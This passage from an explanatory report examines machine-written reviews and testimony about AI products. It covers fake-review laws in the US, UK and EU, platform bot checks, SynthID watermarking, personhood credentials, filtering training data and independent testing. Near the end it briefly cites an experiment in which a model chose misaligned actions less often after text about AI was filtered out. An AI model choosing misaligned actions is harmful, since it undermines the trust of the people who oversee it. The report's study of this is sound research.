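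Both sides expect people to rely more on known sources. Simon and Altay see this mainly as protection. Schroeder and colleagues think it could make debate more reliable, but also warn that celebrities and large brands could crowd out ordinary people. Losing ordinary users' reports could be serious for AI products, since such users noticed the faults in Claude Code that Anthropic's own tests had missed.

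### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Researchers could look for the damage without a detector. In the invented example, people praise reliable systems 50 percentage points more often than unreliable ones, and contamination cuts that gap to 25 points. If machines write a share *c* of the reports and praise reliable and unreliable systems equally often, the gap shrinks to 1 − *c* times its original size, regardless of how often the machines give praise.

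A study could therefore take AI tools whose failure rates independent testers have measured and check, year by year, whether the tools that fail less often still get better reviews. A weakening link would support the warning, and a steady one would support the sceptics. The study would have to compare pairs of tools whose failure rates differ by similar amounts each year, because reviews would also converge if the tools became more alike. Reviews from confirmed customers could serve as a comparison, since changing standards among reviewers should affect those reviews too.

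Testing the argument about attention requires different data. Researchers could record which pages and comments volunteers read before choosing an AI tool. If most volunteers relied on a few named testers, it would matter little that much of the other testimony was machine-written. If they relied on comment threads written by strangers, researchers could check how many of those accounts were coordinated.

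Disbelief is easier to study by experiment. Researchers could show people a true complaint about an AI tool, show a random half of them a reply calling the complaint AI-generated, and ask everyone how often the tool fails. If the reply made their estimates less accurate, false accusations of AI writing would be hiding real faults.

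## Which remedies exist, and is there evidence that they work?

Laws, platform rules and technical tools could all make machine-written testimony rarer or easier to discount, but nobody appears to have shown that any of them has reduced such testimony about AI products. The best evidence so far is that many British firms changed how they handle reviews after a regulator wrote to them. Nearly all the evidence on these remedies, including this example, concerns reviews and posts in general. Another remedy is to test AI systems directly, which gives people something better to rely on than anonymous opinion.

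### Laws against fake reviews

The United States and the United Kingdom punish businesses that write or buy fake reviews. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces the US rule, which took effect on 21 October 2024. It bans reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what happened when they did. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025) gives a maximum penalty of $53,088 per violation.

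The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* covers AI-generated reviews, but using a model is not itself an offence. The nurse who had a model polish an honest review of dictation software would not be breaking the rule. FTC staff guidance also treats claims about experience differently from opinions. An influencer who claims that a chatbot did their taxes perfectly could break the rule if it made three mistakes, but an influencer who only claims to like the chatbot would not, even if they were lying.

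The rule covers only products, services and businesses, so it does not apply to political advocacy such as Acutus's articles against AI laws or the Chinese posts against data centers. It is harder to apply to forum posts, because a review counts only if it appears on a site at least partly devoted to reviews, and a testimonial must be an advertising or promotional message. Praise that a company plants on Reddit for its own tool fits the definition of a testimonial. An invented complaint about a rival's tool may fit neither definition, though it could still break the general law against deceptive practices.

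Enforcement began slowly. By December 2025 the FTC had alleged a breach in one case, according to DLA Piper (2025), and it sent ten warning letters that month. In April 2026 it accused TruHeight, which sells supplements meant to make children taller, of using reviews by its own employees and vendors. The FTC later finalised an order requiring the company and its two principals to pay $750,000. The National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) describes another case, from May, against a company that allegedly posted five-star reviews for home repair businesses that did not exist.

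The largest payment came in November, when the clothing retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*). The settlement also covered delivery times and the origin of cotton, so it is impossible to tell how much of the sum relates to reviews. Shein did not admit liability. None of these three cases concerned an AI product.

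The FTC has become more lenient towards companies that supply AI writing tools. In 2024 it banned the writing service Rytr from generating reviews, after finding that some subscribers had produced hundreds or even thousands. A year later the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* cancelled the ban. The complaint had not alleged that anyone published a false review made with Rytr, and the FTC accepted that drafting a review is a legitimate use. American enforcement must now focus on the businesses that post or buy fake reviews, which are harder to find than toolmakers.

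The penalties could deter a company that expects to be caught. If a fake review earns it $50, the expected fine at the maximum penalty would exceed that even if courts punished only one such review in 1,000. But courts can impose much less than the maximum, and an anonymous seller abroad may face almost no risk of being fined.

The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association that represents over 700 companies, questioned the FTC's view that complying with the rule would cost businesses little. Only 18 members answered its first survey and 19 answered its second. The official who heard the dispute could not determine whether the cost would be minimal.

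The British law places more responsibility on websites than the American rule, which does not require a site that merely hosts reviews to check them. Since April 2025, businesses that publish reviews in the United Kingdom have had to take steps against fake ones, and Cripps' *Fake reviews* (2026) warns that they can be liable even for fakes they did not know about. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces the law, can fine a business up to 10% of its global turnover.

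Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that the CMA examined more than 100 review publishers and wrote to 54 firms, 90% of which made changes. Those changes don't show that fewer fake reviews appeared. TLT's *CMA steps up its crackdown on fake and misleading reviews* reports that the CMA opened its first formal fake-review cases under the new law in March 2026. The cases involve funerals, food delivery and car sales, not software.

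A duty to prevent fake reviews can also harm honest reviewers. A site that deleted every review a detector flagged would delete some genuine ones, probably including a larger share of those by people writing in a second language.

### Labels under the EU's AI Act

EU consumer law bans fake reviews. The EU's AI Act adds two duties that apply to machine-written text whether or not it is true. Companies that provide text generators must mark the output so that software can recognise it, unless the tool only helps with standard editing. Organisations that publish machine-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose its origin, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

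Both duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to give generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, so it is too early to measure any effect. The laws treat the main kinds of text differently:

| Machine-written text | US rule | UK ban | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user's honest review, worded by a model | Allowed | Allowed | At most a machine-readable mark |
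| A company's review from an invented customer | Banned | Banned | Machine-readable mark |
| Anonymous articles on AI policy | Not covered | Not covered | Mark, and disclosure unless an editor takes responsibility |

Of the three, only the AI Act covers political advocacy, and its exception for edited text is broad. A site like Acutus could qualify by naming an editor who approves each article in under a minute. The Act also does not require individuals to disclose that they used a model for personal, non-professional purposes.

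### Rules and checks on platforms

Hacker News banned generated and AI-edited comments in March 2026. In *Ask HN*, levkk proposed a way to flag AI-generated articles. The site's moderator, dang, confirmed the ban on comments but called its enforcement "a separate question". The site had no such rule for the articles people link to. Dang planned to ask users to choose a reason when they flag a submission, with suspected machine writing as one of the choices.

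One user in the same discussion defended such rules by pointing out that when a machine-written document contains a mistake, a reader can't tell whether the author misunderstood the subject or failed to check the model's work. Testimony about AI has the same problem, since readers can question someone who has used a tool but learn little from someone who only pasted in a model's account of it.

The ban on AI editing also affects people who use a model to correct their English, and it invites accusations that are hard to settle. In that discussion, one user called another's comment "clearly ai-written", and the other denied it. No one seems to have compared the share of machine-written comments before and after the ban.

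Reddit allows people to post model-written text, but since 25 March 2026 it has asked accounts it suspects of being bots, and only those, to prove that a person is behind them. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) reports that these accounts can use a passkey, Face ID, World ID or, where the law requires it, a government ID.

Novaknown argues that the University of Zurich's accounts would have passed an identity check because a researcher was behind each one. That is probably right, but Novaknown is wrong that nobody caught them, since Reddit hid the posts of most of the accounts within two weeks. Reddit can therefore catch some covert accounts without proof of identity.

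Reddit also uses its own AI against covert marketing aimed at chatbots, which the moderators of r/biohackers described. MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reports that Reddit's AI tools have cut users' exposure to spam by 20% and remove nearly two million fake votes a day. These figures appear to be Reddit's own, and they do not show how much covert marketing remains or how many genuine posts the tools remove.

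Even if Reddit removed 90% of bought votes, the added cost would hardly discourage a software company that wants a recommendation from ChatGPT. Novaknown found a seller offering comments from established accounts at 20 cents each and votes at two cents each, so two million votes would cost only $40,000. A company that wanted 20 votes to survive the removal would have to buy 200, which would raise its cost from 40 cents to $4.

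### Watermarks

A watermark makes machine-written text easier to recognise by slightly changing how a model picks its words. Google DeepMind described its system, SynthID-Text, in *Nature*, in 2024. It works in four steps:

1. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, as usual.
2. The software draws several candidates according to those probabilities.
3. A secret key, combined with the preceding few tokens, gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1 that looks random to anyone without the key.
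4. The candidates compete in pairs, and the higher score wins, with ties settled at random. The winners go through further rounds with new scores until one is left, and the model writes that token.

Someone with the key can later recompute the scores. Watermarked text contains more high scores than chance would produce. Google tried the watermark on nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no significant difference between users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked text.

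A simplified version with one round shows why length and subject matter. If the two candidates differ, the winner scores 1 three times in four, because it scores 0 only if both candidates do. In unmarked text, a token scores 1 half the time. If both draws produce the same token, there is nothing to choose between. With *c* as the probability of that, the average score of marked text is

1/2 + (1 − *c*)/4

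The average score of *n* unmarked tokens has a standard deviation of 0.5/√*n*. If the candidates always differ, 100 tokens put the average score of marked text five standard deviations above that of unmarked text. If the wording is so predictable that the candidates match 80% of the time, the same separation requires 2,500 tokens. SynthID-Text's extra rounds reduce the number of tokens needed, but the mark in a brief factual review is still weak.

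The larger problem is that a watermark appears only in text from models whose operators add it. Anyone can download an open model and run it without a watermark, and OpenAI has reported that Chinese influence operations prefer to run models on their own computers. Rewording watermarked text with a model that doesn't add a watermark can also remove the original one. The absence of a watermark is therefore poor evidence that a person wrote a text, although its presence is good evidence that a particular company's model did.

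Watermarks would mostly identify people who are not trying to hide anything. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was cautious about releasing a text watermark partly because watermarking could stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing tool.

### Proof that an account belongs to a person

A personhood credential lets someone prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are. Steven Adler and colleagues proposed a general design in 2024. An issuer, such as a government, checks that an applicant is a person who does not already hold one of its credentials. The applicant's phone then stores a secret, and when they join a site, the phone produces a mathematical proof that the secret belongs to a valid credential.

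The phone also combines the secret with the site's name to create a pseudonym. The pseudonym is always the same on one site, so the site can limit each person to one account. It differs between sites, so sites cannot link a person's accounts. World ID, one of the proofs that Reddit accepts, is a system of this kind that relies on iris scans.

Such a limit would make large campaigns harder. The operators of the more than 400 fake accounts that defended Nvidia would have needed credentials from as many people. But a credential proves only that a person holds the account. That person can paste in a model's text, let a program post for them, or rent the credential to a marketing agency. Build American AI's vendors, for example, easily found real influencers to pay.

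Privacy is the main objection. An issuer may hold sensitive documents or body scans, and a badly designed system could reveal where people use their credentials. An engineer who wants to anonymously report a fault in an employer's AI product may not trust a promise that nobody can trace the account. People without a phone or the right documents could be excluded altogether. No one appears to have tested whether credentials reduce fake reviews.

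### Cleaner training data

Developers can try to remove machine-written text before they train a model. Suppose 24% of pages are machine-written, and a detector catches 72% of them while wrongly flagging 3% of human-written pages. If developers removed every flagged page, about 8% of the remaining pages would be machine-written. The real share would probably be higher. The detector Binoculars had roughly these error rates in tests, but it misses much of the text written by recent models.

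Better detectors cost more. At the prices He and Govindan estimated, checking the 443 million FineWeb documents from just two crawls would cost about $30 million with Pangram and $90,000 with Binoculars. Filtering with either detector would also remove some human writing.

The clearest measured benefit of filtering comes from the experiment by Tice and colleagues, in which removing text about AI made a model choose misaligned actions less often. But their filter removed this text regardless of who wrote it, including honest reports of faults. The experiment also tested only the model's behavior, and nobody seems to have measured whether removing machine-written reviews makes a model's claims about AI products more accurate.

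Archives from before 2023 contain very little machine-written text, and research on model collapse suggests that keeping them in training data limits the damage from later machine-written text. But they are nearly useless for judging AI systems because they contain no reviews of current products.

Developers can also pay for human writing, but a licence to use text does not guarantee that a person wrote it. Google pays for Reddit's posts, for example, and Reddit does not check that people wrote them. Text from publishers with named authors and editors is safer to buy, though it includes fewer ordinary users' experiences.

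### Better evidence than testimony

None of these remedies would have corrected the developers in METR's first trial, who were honestly wrong about their own speed. Only measurement revealed the mistake. Who wrote the reviews also matters less when good measurements are available.

If an independent tester runs a transcription tool on 3,000 varied recordings and finds serious mistakes in 15, the estimated failure rate is 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3% to 0.8%. Anonymous reviews can't provide such a figure, however many there are, because nobody knows how many users had no problem and wrote nothing.

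Developers publish many test results themselves and can choose which ones to release. Announcing each test in advance and publishing every result would prevent this selection. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study of Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good models received scores that differed only by chance, the best score would on average be about two standard deviations too high. Meta's versions probably differed in quality too, so luck may explain only part of a top score.

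The law provides some check on developers' claims. When the FTC cancelled the Rytr order, it promised to keep acting against companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do, and cited its order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer".

Incident reports can reveal rare failures that a test misses, but a count of incidents doesn't show how often a system fails. A chatbot with 40 reported errors in a million conversations may be much safer than one with 10 in 10,000. Companies that look hardest for faults may also report the most, so comparing raw counts would penalise them for honesty.

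Reproducible tests let readers check a claim without trusting the person who makes it. The reproducible examples that Claude Code users posted would have been just as useful if a model had written them up. But developers may train later models on public tests, deliberately or not, which inflates their scores. Even a fair test may not resemble a reader's own work, as the vibe-testing study found with beginners.

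It is also uncertain whether people would use this evidence. Researchers could test this by giving one group a tool's measured failure rate, another its reviews, and a third both. They could then compare how accurately each group predicts the tool's mistakes and how carefully each checks its work.
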